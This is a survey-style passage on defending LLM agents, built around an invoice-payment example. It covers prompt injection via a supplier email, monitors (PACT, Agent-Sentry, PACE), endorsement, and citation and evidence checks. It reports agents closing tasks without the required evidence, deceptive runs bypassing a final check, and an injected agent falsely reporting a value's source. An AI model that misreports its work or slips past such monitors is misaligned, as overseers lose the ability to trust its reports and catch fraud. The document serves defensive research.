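| Argument | Role | Minimum trust | Forbidden origin | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Target | Trusted | Email | None |
| Reference | Content | External | None | None |
| Amount | Control | External | None | Must equal the approved amount |

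None of the six roles fits an amount well, so this contract uses an obligation instead. The invoice may supply the 48,000 figure, but a program must compare it with the manager's approval before the payment goes ahead.

Just before the call, the monitor checks that each argument meets the minimum trust level, has no forbidden origin, and has no incomplete obligations. Account A, which comes from the register, passes. The reference has only external trust, but that is enough for content. Account B fails on both trust and origin.

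PACT's default settings would mishandle this invoice in two ways. They require at least user trust for a target but count the result of an internal lookup only as tool output, so the monitor would block account A until the company specified that the register's bank field is trusted. They would also let account B pass if a clerk copied it from the email into the request, because the number would then have user trust. The contract above prevents this by requiring full trust for accounts.

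The record of origins matters when a value passes through several tools. Suppose the agent saves account B's number in an internal note and reads it back later. If the company has rated the notes tool too highly, the number may have a higher trust level, but the payment still fails because "email" is still among its origins. In Fan and colleagues' controlled tests, removing this memory of earlier steps reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%.

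PACT also allows endorsement, in which a trusted procedure issues a certificate for a value that failed a test. The certificate names the failed test, the procedure, the roles in which the value may be used and the highest trust level it may reach. If a clerk has confirmed account B by phone, the certified value lists both "email" and the phone check as origins, and it can serve as a target but not as a command. For the contract above, the certificate would have to cover the ban on email as well as the trust test. The certificate has no field for a vendor or an expiry date, so the company would need to add those to stop someone from using account B for another supplier's invoice.

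### How well PACT works

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 short scenarios with perfect labels, and it made the right decision in all of them. Their version of CaMeL blocked six of the nine legitimate actions, and their version of FIDES blocked three and missed five of the eight attacks. But these versions were simplified, and they treat both systems as making one decision per call, although FIDES can set rules for single arguments and CaMeL's policies can require a particular argument to come from a trusted source. The scenarios are therefore better evidence for argument-level rules in general than for PACT's advantage over the other two systems.

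They then ran five models on AgentDojo, with PACT working out the roles and origins automatically. The results for the three models that Fan and colleagues consider strongest were:

| Model | No defence: tasks done / attacks failed | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

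PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL with the same security score. It completed 4 to 13 points fewer than an agent with no defence. The security score of 100% is limited evidence, because there were only 27 attacks and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so PACT had to stop only one to three more. A defence that fails one time in ten could get through 27 attacks without a failure by luck. For the two weaker models, the security score is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table.

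PACT's weak point is its automatic labeling. It infers roles from the names and descriptions of arguments. It traces origins first through exact matches with earlier values, then with fixed rules, and finally with a language model. On 20 real tools, it labeled 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins correctly. Wrong roles mostly caused false blocks. The most dangerous error was giving a tool's output too much trust, because the later checks then find no violation.

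Systematic errors in assigning roles do far more harm than random ones. PACT still blocked 88% of attacks when Fan and colleagues assigned half the roles wrongly at random, but only 40% when they labelled every target as content. A company can avoid much of this harm by writing the contracts for its riskiest tools by hand. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and allowed all 267 legitimate calls. Origins are harder to label correctly by hand because the agent produces new values on every run.

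PACT also does not stop bad content where content is allowed. If the email contains the wrong reference, the monitor lets it through, and the supplier may credit the payment to another customer.

### Agent-Sentry and PACE

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and two colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to work without written contracts. The monitor learns normal behaviour from an agent's past runs, including which tools the agent uses and where their arguments usually come from. It allows actions that look normal and blocks those that look malicious. If an action fits neither description, the monitor checks whether the argument values have appeared before and whether they come from trusted sources. A language model classifies any remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the attacks that would have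 succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

This suits a company with many tools and few people to write rules, but missing one attack in 18 is a lot for a bank transfer. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that these reports are not fully trustworthy. An agent influenced by a planted instruction could report that account B came from the register.

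*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on what a call would do. It breaks each call into concrete effects and compares them with an authorisation derived only from the authenticated user's request, which can include a budget and an expiry date. Paying the invoice twice would pass PACT's tests both times, since every value has a proper origin. PACE could block the second payment because the request authorised spending 48,000 euros and the two payments would total 96,000.

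Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14, and it reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. Most of the gain in security came from the check on effects. PACE also traces paths by which untrusted data could reach a harmful action, and the formal guarantees hold only if the monitor keeps those paths cut. The version in the experiments could restore a call that the path check had blocked, so the guarantees do not cover the version that was tested.

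### Why labels spread

All of these systems work best when values stay separate, but a model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists choosing which parts of the model's input to label separately as an open challenge. If the model reads the register and the email and then writes a summary, the safe choice is to label the whole summary untrusted, along with anything based on it. This spread of the untrusted label is called label creep, and over a long task it can leave the agent with very little that it may act on.

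Girrens and Wang measured how flow checks affect task completion in their own system, SPA, which fixes its plan in advance like CaMeL and tracks both trust and secrecy. SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. No attack succeeded with the checks on, but many of the plans the checks rejected were legitimate, because ordinary work often requires acting on outside information.

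Dividing the work among several agents might help, since a label acquired by one agent need not reach the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without running any language model. Each task consisted of tool calls, 20 in most experiments, some of which needed the output of others. The researchers marked some of the calls as sensitive and spread all of them among five or more agents. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on sensitive information, stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. They measured the loss as the share of tool calls that were sensitive or happened in a sensitive state.

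The loss varied with how the agents were connected. In a star, every message goes through a central agent, which soon becomes sensitive and passes the label on. In a full mesh, every agent can write directly to every other. Across nine networks, those with denser connections tended to lose less (correlation −0.96). With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than a network with exactly the connections the task required, and a ring lost about 3 points more.

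Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's memory held less. But every connection needs monitoring, and a full mesh has 10 connections for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss in every network tested, and seems to need less monitoring than adding agents. In the invoice example, one agent could be limited to reading supplier emails.

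Even the ideal network layout did not eliminate the loss, because an agent that needs sensitive information for its next step has to receive it however the company arranges the connections. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels. The simulation is simplified. In practice, a sensitive call is not necessarily blocked and agents pass information along less regularly, so the direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their size.

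Another approach is to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it does not inherit the labels of the others. *GIF* (2026) estimates the flow of information between individual tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. However, even a strong influence can be legitimate. The payment reference should depend on the email, and an accurate estimate would show that it does, but not whether it is allowed to. *GIF* tests using a language model to decide whether an influence is allowed, which again makes the result depend on a model's judgement.

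### Endorsement and who may grant it

Declassification lowers a value's secrecy label so that more people may see it. It is the secrecy counterpart of endorsement. Both are deliberate exceptions to the rule that labels only become more restrictive, and either can undo the protection if anyone can grant it for any value.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds endorsement to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. In the paper's example, an email lists ten things to do. The user has to approve ten separate actions if the agent reads the list as untrusted text, but can instead endorse the email first and let the agent carry out all ten without asking again. Prudentia also tells the agent what the policies are, so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, the number of times the agent needed a person fell from 36.8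 with FIDES to 19.2 with Prudentia, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Fewer interruptions could improve security, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. But the experiment counted requests assuming a person would approve them, and did not test whether real users notice a bad one. Endorsing an email in advance may also be harder than approving a specific payment, because the user has to spot the one harmful line among ten before seeing what the agent will do with it.

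Endorsing too much at once is dangerous. In the invoice example, if the user endorses the body of the supplier's email so that the agent can use the reference, account B becomes trusted too. PACT's certificates are safer here because each applies to one value in particular roles. The agent doesn't need an endorsement for the reference, since the contract already accepts it as content.

Whoever grants an endorsement needs authority over the question it settles. The person responsible for the vendor register can endorse bank details, and the named manager can endorse the amount. The agent's user may be neither of these people, but CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is trusted. That assumption makes sense for a personal assistant, but a company would not let a junior clerk change a supplier's bank account just because the clerk gave the agent its task.

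The agent should not be able to endorse its own sources either, even indirectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for describing agents in which a result remains untrusted if untrusted data caused the program to reach the endorsement step. Under this rule, a supplier's email could not trigger endorsement of the new account number it contains. Someone with authority over the register would have to start the process. In the same language, endorsing a secret does not make it public.

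A second language model can be used to decide whether an agent's output may be released. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the protected records with the proposed output and approves the release only if the two are unrelated. This call never sees the conversation that may have misled the agent, but it does see the output, so an attacker who can influence the output may be able to influence the decision. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under access controls, allows models to block a release or refer it to someone else but not to approve it. That seems better for serious decisions, since a mistaken model can then delay a release but cannot cause a leak.

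Declassification may need to be narrower still. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia and preferred to have the user approve each disclosure, because whether one is appropriate depends so much on the situation. *Agent libOS* allows a release to be used only once and ties it to a particular agent, destination and content, and to specific versions of the sources and the policy. If a manager clears a report for the company's auditor and someone then edits the report, the clearance no longer applies. Neither system can control what the auditor does with the report after receiving it.

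## Tying decisions and completed work to evidence

Labels limit which sources may supply a value, but an agent also gives reasons for its decisions and reports when it has finished. Before paying the invoice, it might write "The purchase order allows this payment" and cite the order, then mark the task complete afterwards. A label can show that the order came from a trusted folder, but not that the order allows the payment or that the bank sent any money.

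### Four questions about a cited source

| Question | For the purchase order | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Is there an order with this number? | A program can look it up |
| Does it support the claim? | Does the order cover these goods, and do 48,000 euros remain under its cap? | A program can check the sums, but someone may have to judge whether the goods match |
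| Did it govern the decision? | Was the order in force, issued with authority and applicable to this purchase? | A program can check dates and status if the company records them, but whether the order applies often needs judgement |
| Did the agent rely on it? | Did the order lead the agent to approve the payment, or did the agent look for an order to cite afterwards? | The citation cannot settle this, but an experiment that changes the sources can give evidence |

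A citation can pass some of these tests and fail others. An invented court case in a legal filing fails because it does not exist. An expired purchase order exists and may cover the right goods, but it does not govern the payment.

Whether the agent relied on the cited evidence matters even if the citation passes the other tests. If the agent approves every invoice from this vendor by default and then attaches the current order, it will probably keep approving invoices after the company cancels the order.

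### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

A log can show whether the agent opened the source it cites. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a reviewer examined 33 citations. In 20 of them, the system had never retrieved the cited source and had taken at least part of the claim from another document it had retrieved. The reviewer also compared 28 citations with excerpts from the cited sources. The excerpts fully supported eight claims, partly supported eight and did not support the other 12. Even when the system had retrieved the cited source directly, the excerpt did not support the claim in five of 12 cases. Some of the missing support may have been elsewhere in those sources.

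A program can search for a reported number, but finding a match doesn't show that the number is attributed to the right result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested automated checkers on papers written by AI research agents, which sometimes attribute a real number to the wrong result. A simple checker that looked only for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that an annotator had marked as having the wrong source or no source. A stricter checker also scored whether the number came from the result that the paper named. On 60 new claims, 95% of the numbers it certified were correctly attributed, but it certified only 34% of the correctly attributed numbers. A checker like this could save a reviewer from checking about a third of the correctly attributed claims, but failing it is not evidence that a claim is wrong.

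### Citations added after the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds passages for a language model to answer from. The model may instead write an answer it learned in training and then look for a passage that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depended on the cited document.

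Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be made to cite the wrong passage. They gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After they added four words of the answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

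The model switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model would have received the same input as before and given the same citations, so the added words caused the switch.

This comparison is important because a similar test can be very misleading without it. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the added words, it cited the passage every time.

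Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. But the test measures how often four matching words can lead to a citation, so the share of ordinary citations that the model adds afterwards could be higher or lower.

They also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents received fixed passages instead of searching for their own, and larger models may behave differently.

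A citation is weak evidence of how an agent reached its decision, and a log of what the agent read is only slightly better. If a source may have contributed to a claim but nobody has recorded that it supports the claim, Wang and colleagues call the connection a candidate link, which does not count as support.

### Binding each claim to a unit of evidence

"The purchase order allows this payment" combines four claims: the order is in force, it covers the goods, its cap is 50,000 euros, and earlier invoices have left enough of that sum for this payment. If an agent cites only the order, a reader may not notice that one of these claims has no evidence. Supporting the last claim requires the payment records as well as the order.

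GAVEL, a fact-checking system by Xu, Li and Sheng (2026), breaks statements into elementary subclaims. According to Salas, it ties each subclaim to a unit of evidence and then validates the citations with deterministic checks.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes such a binding in more detail. Each unit carries one claim and its locators, which are exact addresses such as a sheet and cell in a spreadsheet or the identifier of a tool call. The type of claim determines which locators it needs. A claim that one event came before another must point to two distinct events, and a claim that two records disagree must point to both. The verifier rejects any claim with missing locators before considering its content. For the remaining claims, it fetches the cited material itself from the stored record of the run and tries to check each claim mechanically.

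A successful check verifies a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. For example, finding 50,000 in the cell for the cap verifies "The cap is 50,000 euros" but not "This payment is within the cap."

Other claims need a judge. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026), several agents debate a question, another writes up their conclusions, and a model checks whether the evidence collected during the session entails the write-up. If the model's entailment score is below 0.95, the system tries to repair the write-up a limited number of times. If that fails, it publishes a report of the disagreement instead. The evidence includes the transcript of the debate, so a false statement might pass because an agent said it during the debate.

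Strict evidence rules can also block decisions that have valid evidence. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) audited 690 decisions that had failed an evidence check. Of these, 159 would have passed if the check had accepted quotations with the right fields and values but a different field order or number format. In 127 failed reviews of procurement cases, the models had read every source they cited, but the rules accepted only certain source identifiers, so the evidence was rejected without a check of its contents. Some of that evidence might still have been incomplete. A company should therefore normalise formatting, such as how numbers are written, before comparing evidence, and record whether each failure concerns format or substance.

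### Checking the evidence before a tool call

She and her colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, a monitor that applies their requirement that every tool call be traceable to evidence. It deals with honest mistakes, not attacks. In the notation below, the agent proposes tool t with arguments a in response to a user's request q. The tool's documentation is d, the agent's current subtask is s, and e is a piece of evidence from the request or earlier tool results.

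```
Tool:            there are d and s such that
                 SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q)

Parameters:      CanAddress(d, a, s), and for every parameter p with value v in a
                 there is an e such that DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

Interpretation:  no different call (t', a') also passes both tests for s
```

If the user asks the agent to request 30 dollars from a friend, trying to send 30 dollars instead fails the tool test, and requesting 300 dollars fails the parameter test. A value does not have to appear word for word in the evidence, so the agent may derive 1,700 dollars from two months' rent at 850 dollars a month. The interpretation test fails if the user says "handle it" about a payment request, because the agent could either pay or decline.

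ProvenanceGuard checks only calls that change something outside the agent, and it uses a language model for most of the tests. It hides the proposed action from the model during the interpretation test so that the model does not simply justify that action.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that judged each action in one step, and with a single prompt that described the provenance tests. They averaged the results over 11 models:

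| | Direct judgement | Provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The cases from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve requests that leave out necessary information, which is what the interpretation test checks for. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors. There, most of the improvement in detection came from the provenance questions, while the three separate stages mainly reduced interruptions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more faulty WorkBench runs with ProvenanceGuard than with direct judgement, though the differences were small. Only 34 correct runs came from Agent-SafetyBench, too few to show whether the rise in interruptions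 there was real.

The checks cost an average of about one cent per case across four commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for direct judgement. They took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

ProvenanceGuard does not check text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, because such text has no single source. It also takes the subtask from the agent's own plan, so a call that fits a bad plan can pass. The benchmarks did not include the agents' plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them.

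In the invoice example, both account numbers have a traceable source, so the parameter test may pass for either. The interpretation test should then reject both payments, because in each case the agent could pay the other account instead. Rejecting the payment to account A would be a false block. An instruction to use the bank details in the register would prevent this.

### Requiring database rows to derive from other rows

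Much of a company's evidence is already in a database, which can trace its results exactly to their source data. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) uses this tracing to enforce rules on the queries that agents write. In one example, an agent that files business expenses might invent an expense without a receipt, copy the wrong field from a receipt, or combine fields from two receipts. The rule for this agent requires each new expense row to derive from a receipt and carry that receipt's identifier.

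For the invoice, a similar rule in their policy language might be:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Register
SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Register.vendor = Payments.vendor AND Register.account = Payments.account
ON FAIL KILL
```

"SINK" applies the rule to anything the agent writes to the payments table. "SOURCE REQUIRED" requires at least one row of the register to contribute to each new payment. The constraint requires the vendor and account to match that row, and "KILL" cancels the query if they do not. If the agent types in a payment to account B, no register row contributes and the database rejects it.

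The rules must give the same result however the database carries out a query. A database may rearrange a calculation for speed, which changes its provenance formula but not its meaning. For example, if either the manager or the director may approve an invoice, its justification can be written as r·o·i·(m + d) or as r·o·i·m + r·o·i·d. A rule that counted each appearance of an input would give five for the first formula and eight for the second. Summers and Wu therefore apply rules to the fully expanded formula, which lists each complete combination of inputs separately.

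Recording the full provenance of every result can slow a query by a factor of up to 10,000. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes Passant, a program that avoids this slowdown by adding to the query only what is needed to enforce a given rule. In the paper's example, public users may see only statistics based on at least three people. The database counts the people behind each statistic while calculating it, then drops any row with a count below three.

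Passant added almost no time on average across five database systems in TPC-H, a standard set of business queries. The main exception was a query that normally stops at the first matching row, because Passant can't stop there and still trace the inputs correctly. In a separate test of 1,000 updates, 30% of which broke a rule, Passant and GPT-5.2 both made every decision correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. Language models did worse when Summers and Wu asked them to check up to 32 rules on the results of larger queries. However, the models were given only the first 100 rows of each result, which makes a rule about the whole table much harder to check.

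Passant covers one query at a time, so an agent that can edit the register could still add account B first and pay it afterwards. Passant does not yet support queries that involve negation or recursion. It applies to evidence in emails and scanned documents only after someone has entered that evidence into the database.

### How MATRIX connects decisions to work

Salas built a prototype called MATRIX that records why an agent made a decision, which tasks follow from it and what evidence completed them. Its log is append-only, so new entries never overwrite old ones. Language models interpret documents, propose decisions and do the work, while a deterministic program controls what may enter the record:

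1. The company's rules and facts enter the record with version numbers.
2. A model proposes a decision and names the records that apply to it. The program checks that these came from the logged search and that the proposal contains any references the company requires.
3. The program issues tasks, each with conditions for starting and a definition of done, which lists the evidence needed to finish.
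4. Each attempt at a task produces a completion receipt, and the program compares its evidence with the definition of done.
5. If the evidence falls short, the task stays open and the agent may try again. After a set number of failures, MATRIX escalates the task.

Salas defines correct citation using two sets: G, the records that govern a decision, and C, the records the agent cites as governing it. The citations are sound if every cited record governs the decision (C ⊆ G) and complete if the agent has cited every governing record (G ⊆ C).

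The program cannot determine G itself, so a model identifies which records apply, and it can be wrong. But the program can enforce a requirement to include a particular reference. In one test, the model omitted a required fact about a preferred vendor in all three runs. MATRIX reported the omission to the model and accepted a corrected proposal before any work began. Without MATRIX, the omission remained, although the business outcome was the same.

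### Right actions with the wrong citations

Salas compared direct retrieval, in which a model searches the records and then chooses an action and gives citations, with governed retrieval, in which a separate model call first decides which records apply. He used 13 invented records and ran each of five scenarios three times with Phi-4, a small language model. In three scenarios, one policy governed the decision. The other two, a harmless change to an internal theme and an unresolved proposal to use biometric data, had no governing record. The search results also contained distractors such as drafts and expired waivers.

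One version of governed retrieval ran only when an earlier planning step had flagged the decision as needing it. The other ran every time.

| | Direct retrieval | Governed when flagged | Always governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action chosen | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs citing a non-governing record | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Model calls, excluding shared planning | 15 | 21 | 26 |

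The comparison was reasonably fair because the direct model received the same information about each record's status and an instruction to reject drafts, expired waivers and similar documents.

However, the six faulty runs contain only two distinct mistakes. Direct retrieval cited two irrelevant records in all three runs of the theme change, and a research note in all three runs of the biometric proposal. Half of flagged governance's advantage came from skipping the search for the theme change, which left nothing irrelevant to cite. The always-governed version did search, and it accepted an irrelevant exception in two of its runs.

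Salas wrote the scenarios and records himself, and repeating a scenario measures only how stable the model's answer is. The governed paths also used more model calls, so a direct system with an extra citation check might do just as well. The study is good evidence that bad citations can go unnoticed when the action is correct, but we can't tell from it how often this happens in real companies. Other researchers can't easily measure this with existing tests either, because Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the whole chain from evidence to outcome.

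### Tasks that an agent closes without evidence

In another of Salas's studies, a company had to complete six tasks to take on a new vendor. Phi-4 made a plan and then reviewed it against a checklist, which included the question of what independent evidence would prove each task complete. The reviewed plan was correct in every run. But when the agent carried it out, it claimed to have completed the data processing agreement without the required evidence.

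Without receipt checking, the agent closed the work anyway in all three runs. MATRIX blocked the closure in all three and kept the unfinished task open. In a second version of the test, MATRIX reported what was missing and allowed another attempt. It accepted the agreement once the agent supplied a countersigned copy, and kept the failed attempt on record.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The agent without MATRIX had no independent check and closed tasks based on its own claims, so one unsupported claim was enough to cause a failure. Salas acknowledges that the perfect scores mainly show that the program follows its specification. The study still shows that even a successful plan review does not replace checking the completed work. A second model could do that checking, provided it receives evidence from outside the agent and can keep the task open.

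The check must also cover every way of closing a task. In a later test, an experimental version of MATRIX wrongly closed two of three deceptive runs because a revised response from the model bypassed the final check. Salas changed the program to recalculate the verdict from the evidence each time and reject any proposed verdict that contradicts it.

### A receipt for the invoice

For the invoice, the task and its receipts might look like this:

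```
Task:       Pay the invoice
Relied on:  Register entry v7, purchase order v2, invoice, manager's approval
Done when:  The bank has booked exactly one transfer of 48,000 euros to account A

Receipt 1:  Agent's message "Payment sent"            Rejected: no bank record
Receipt 2:  Bank reference with status "pending"      Rejected: not yet booked
Receipt 3:  Bank record of one booked transfer        Accepted
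```

The agent sends the money only once, and the later receipts contain better evidence for the same transfer. For many tasks, such as a failed file upload, the natural response to a rejected receipt is to do the work again. Repeating this transfer could pay the vendor twice, so the company has to specify that the agent may look for more evidence but may not send the money again.

The program that checks the receipt should get the transfer record directly from the bank, not from a screenshot or copied statement supplied by the agent. *Veritas* (2026), a system that uses an agent to write checks for other agents' tasks, has a suitable rule for conflicting evidence. If comparing the system's state before and after the task can show whether a requirement was met, the check must use that result regardless of what the agent says in its dialogue. So if the bank has no record of the transfer, the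 task is incomplete, however detailed the agent's report. Veritas only instructs the agent that writes the check to follow this rule, so a person should still review the check before relying on it for payments.

The bank's record proves only that the money moved, so the checks made before payment must support the "Relied on" line. Some requirements may have no usable evidence. For example, if nobody has inspected the delivery, the receipt cannot establish that the goods match the order. *Veritas* tells the agent to skip such requirements rather than invent a test for them. A company should list them on the receipt as unchecked, so that the clerk who reads "Accepted" knows that someone still has to inspect the delivery.

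## Keeping memory and shared state consistent

A receipt can prove that the bank sent the money, but the records behind a payment can change while the agent is still working. Suppose the agent reads the purchase order at nine, concludes that a payment of 48,000 euros is under the 50,000 cap, and saves this conclusion in memory shared with other agents. At eleven, the purchasing department lowers the cap to 45,000. The saved conclusion is now wrong, but another agent may still read it at noon and pay.

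### How shared records come to disagree

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale read | An agent checks a payment against a cap that it read before purchasing lowered it |
| Late write | An agent that started before the change saves "cap: 50,000" afterwards and overwrites the correction |
| Dirty read | An agent acts on the note "account B confirmed", which a colleague drafted while still waiting for the vendor to answer the phone |
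| Contradictory records | The purchase order gives a cap of 45,000 and the contract gives 50,000 |
| Outdated conclusion | "48,000 is allowed" stays in memory after the cap has changed |

These problems are familiar from databases, but a model may take seconds or minutes to act on a value it has read, which leaves more time for others to change it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user then moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, but the first agent still books the flight for the 14th, even though every program has worked as designed. Khan also reproduced a real bug in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

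### Withdrawing a conclusion along with its reasons

Researchers worked on the problem of outdated conclusions long before language models existed. Salas cites the truth maintenance systems of Jon Doyle (1979) and Johan de Kleer (1986) as forerunners of his own design. A truth maintenance system stores each conclusion with its justification, the premises it rests on. If a premise is removed, the system withdraws every conclusion that relied on it and has no independent justification, then repeats the process for conclusions that relied on those.

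An agent that withdraws a conclusion stops relying on it but does not assert its opposite. If the order's cap changes, the conclusion that the payment is within the cap loses its support, and the agent has to redo the calculation to find out whether it is still true.

Belief revision is a related theory about which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. Its best-known form comes from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985), and its main principle is to give up as little as possible. Suppose an agent believes that the warehouse logs only goods that have arrived, and that the log lists this delivery. It then learns that the goods have not arrived. It must give up one of the two beliefs, but logic alone does not determine which, so the agent needs a way to rank them. For example, it could trust the warehouse's general practice more than a single log entry.

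An agent that gives up as few beliefs as possible can also keep a conclusion after losing its only premise, as long as nothing contradicts the conclusion. This is a poor rule for payments, because a company needs a current reason to pay. Truth maintenance works better here because it withdraws conclusions that have lost their support, though the company still needs a ranking to decide which of two conflicting premises to keep.

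### When the cap falls to 45,000

For the invoice, the stored justifications might look like this:

```
Premises
  P1  Purchase order v2: cap of 50,000        (v3 now says 45,000)
  P2  Invoice: 48,000, genuine and unpaid
  P3  Vendor register: account A
  P4  Manager's approval of 48,000

Derived records
  C1  "48,000 is within the cap"              from P1, P2
  C2  "This payment is allowed"               from C1, P3, P4
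  C3  Weekly summary: "one invoice to pay"    from C2
  C4  Payment order waiting in the queue      from C2
```

Once version 3 replaces P1, C1 loses its support, and so do C2, C3 and C4, which depend on it. The system should cancel the queued payment and rebuild the summary. The invoice and the register entry can stay, since neither depended on the cap, and nobody has to verify account A again. The agent then repeats the calculation and finds that the payment is 3,000 euros too high. If the invoice had been for 44,000, the same records would have lost their support, but the agent could have rebuilt them using version 3.

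The manager's approval is harder to handle. If she approved the payment because it fit under the cap, P4 also depends on P1 and she has to look at it again. If she only confirmed that the price was right, her approval stands, but it doesn't allow the company to exceed the new cap. A program can tell these cases apart only if someone recorded what she relied on.

The reason the cap changed also matters. If purchasing lowered it on Wednesday, a payment made on Monday was allowed, and the records should continue to show that. But if 50,000 was a typing error and the cap had always been 45,000, Monday's payment was never allowed. The memory should therefore store both the period when a value applied and the time someone entered it. If the cap was mistyped, withdrawing the conclusion that the payment was allowed corrects the records but does not recover the money. The company has to ask for a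 refund or get the excess approved.

### Isolation levels

Truth maintenance deals with what follows from a change. Databases have a separate set of tools for changes that happen while others are working. A transaction groups several reads and writes so that they take effect together or not at all. The isolation level determines how far transactions running at the same time may affect one another. Four common levels are:

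| Level | What a transaction can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Very little, since it may see others' unfinished writes | An agent acts on a draft |
| Read committed | Every value it reads was final when it read it | The cap changes between the check and the payment |
| Snapshot isolation | It sees the data as they stood when it began, and cannot overwrite a value that someone has changed since | Two agents each pay 30,000 under the same cap of 50,000 |
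| Serialisable | The result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time | The data may be false, or may have changed since the agent read them |

The problem in the third row is called write skew. Both agents see 50,000 euros remaining and both add a payment. Since they write to different database rows, neither overwrites the other, and together they spend 60,000. A serialisable database would stop one of the payments.

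Even a serialisable database can accept the 48,000 euro payment if the agent's transaction began before the cap fell, because serialisability allows the database to order the payment before the change. The company wants a stricter guarantee that the cap the agent relied on is still in force when the transaction commits.

Agents share more than database rows. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists prompts, memories, unfinished files and outside effects among the things they can conflict over, and notes that an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. A database cannot roll back a sent email, so at best the company can send a second one to correct it.

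### How MemTX decides what an agent may believe

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a program that sits between agents and their shared memory. Its main principle is that writing something to memory should not be enough to make it a belief that other agents may act on. Each record contains a thing, an attribute and a value, such as "purchase order, cap, 45,000". It also includes its source, the records it derives from, the period in which it is valid, who may read it, and how confident the writer was.

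A record matures in stages:

```
raw -> tentative -> validated -> committed -> safe to act on
```

MemTX quarantines a record that fails a check, marks a record as superseded when a newer value replaces it, and can revoke a record permanently. An agent's drafts are tentative, and other agents cannot see them under the normal settings.

When an agent asks to commit its drafts, MemTX runs four checks on each one, in this order:

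1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of 0.9 or more, as users and highly trusted tools do.
2. **Validity.** The record's validity period must include the present.
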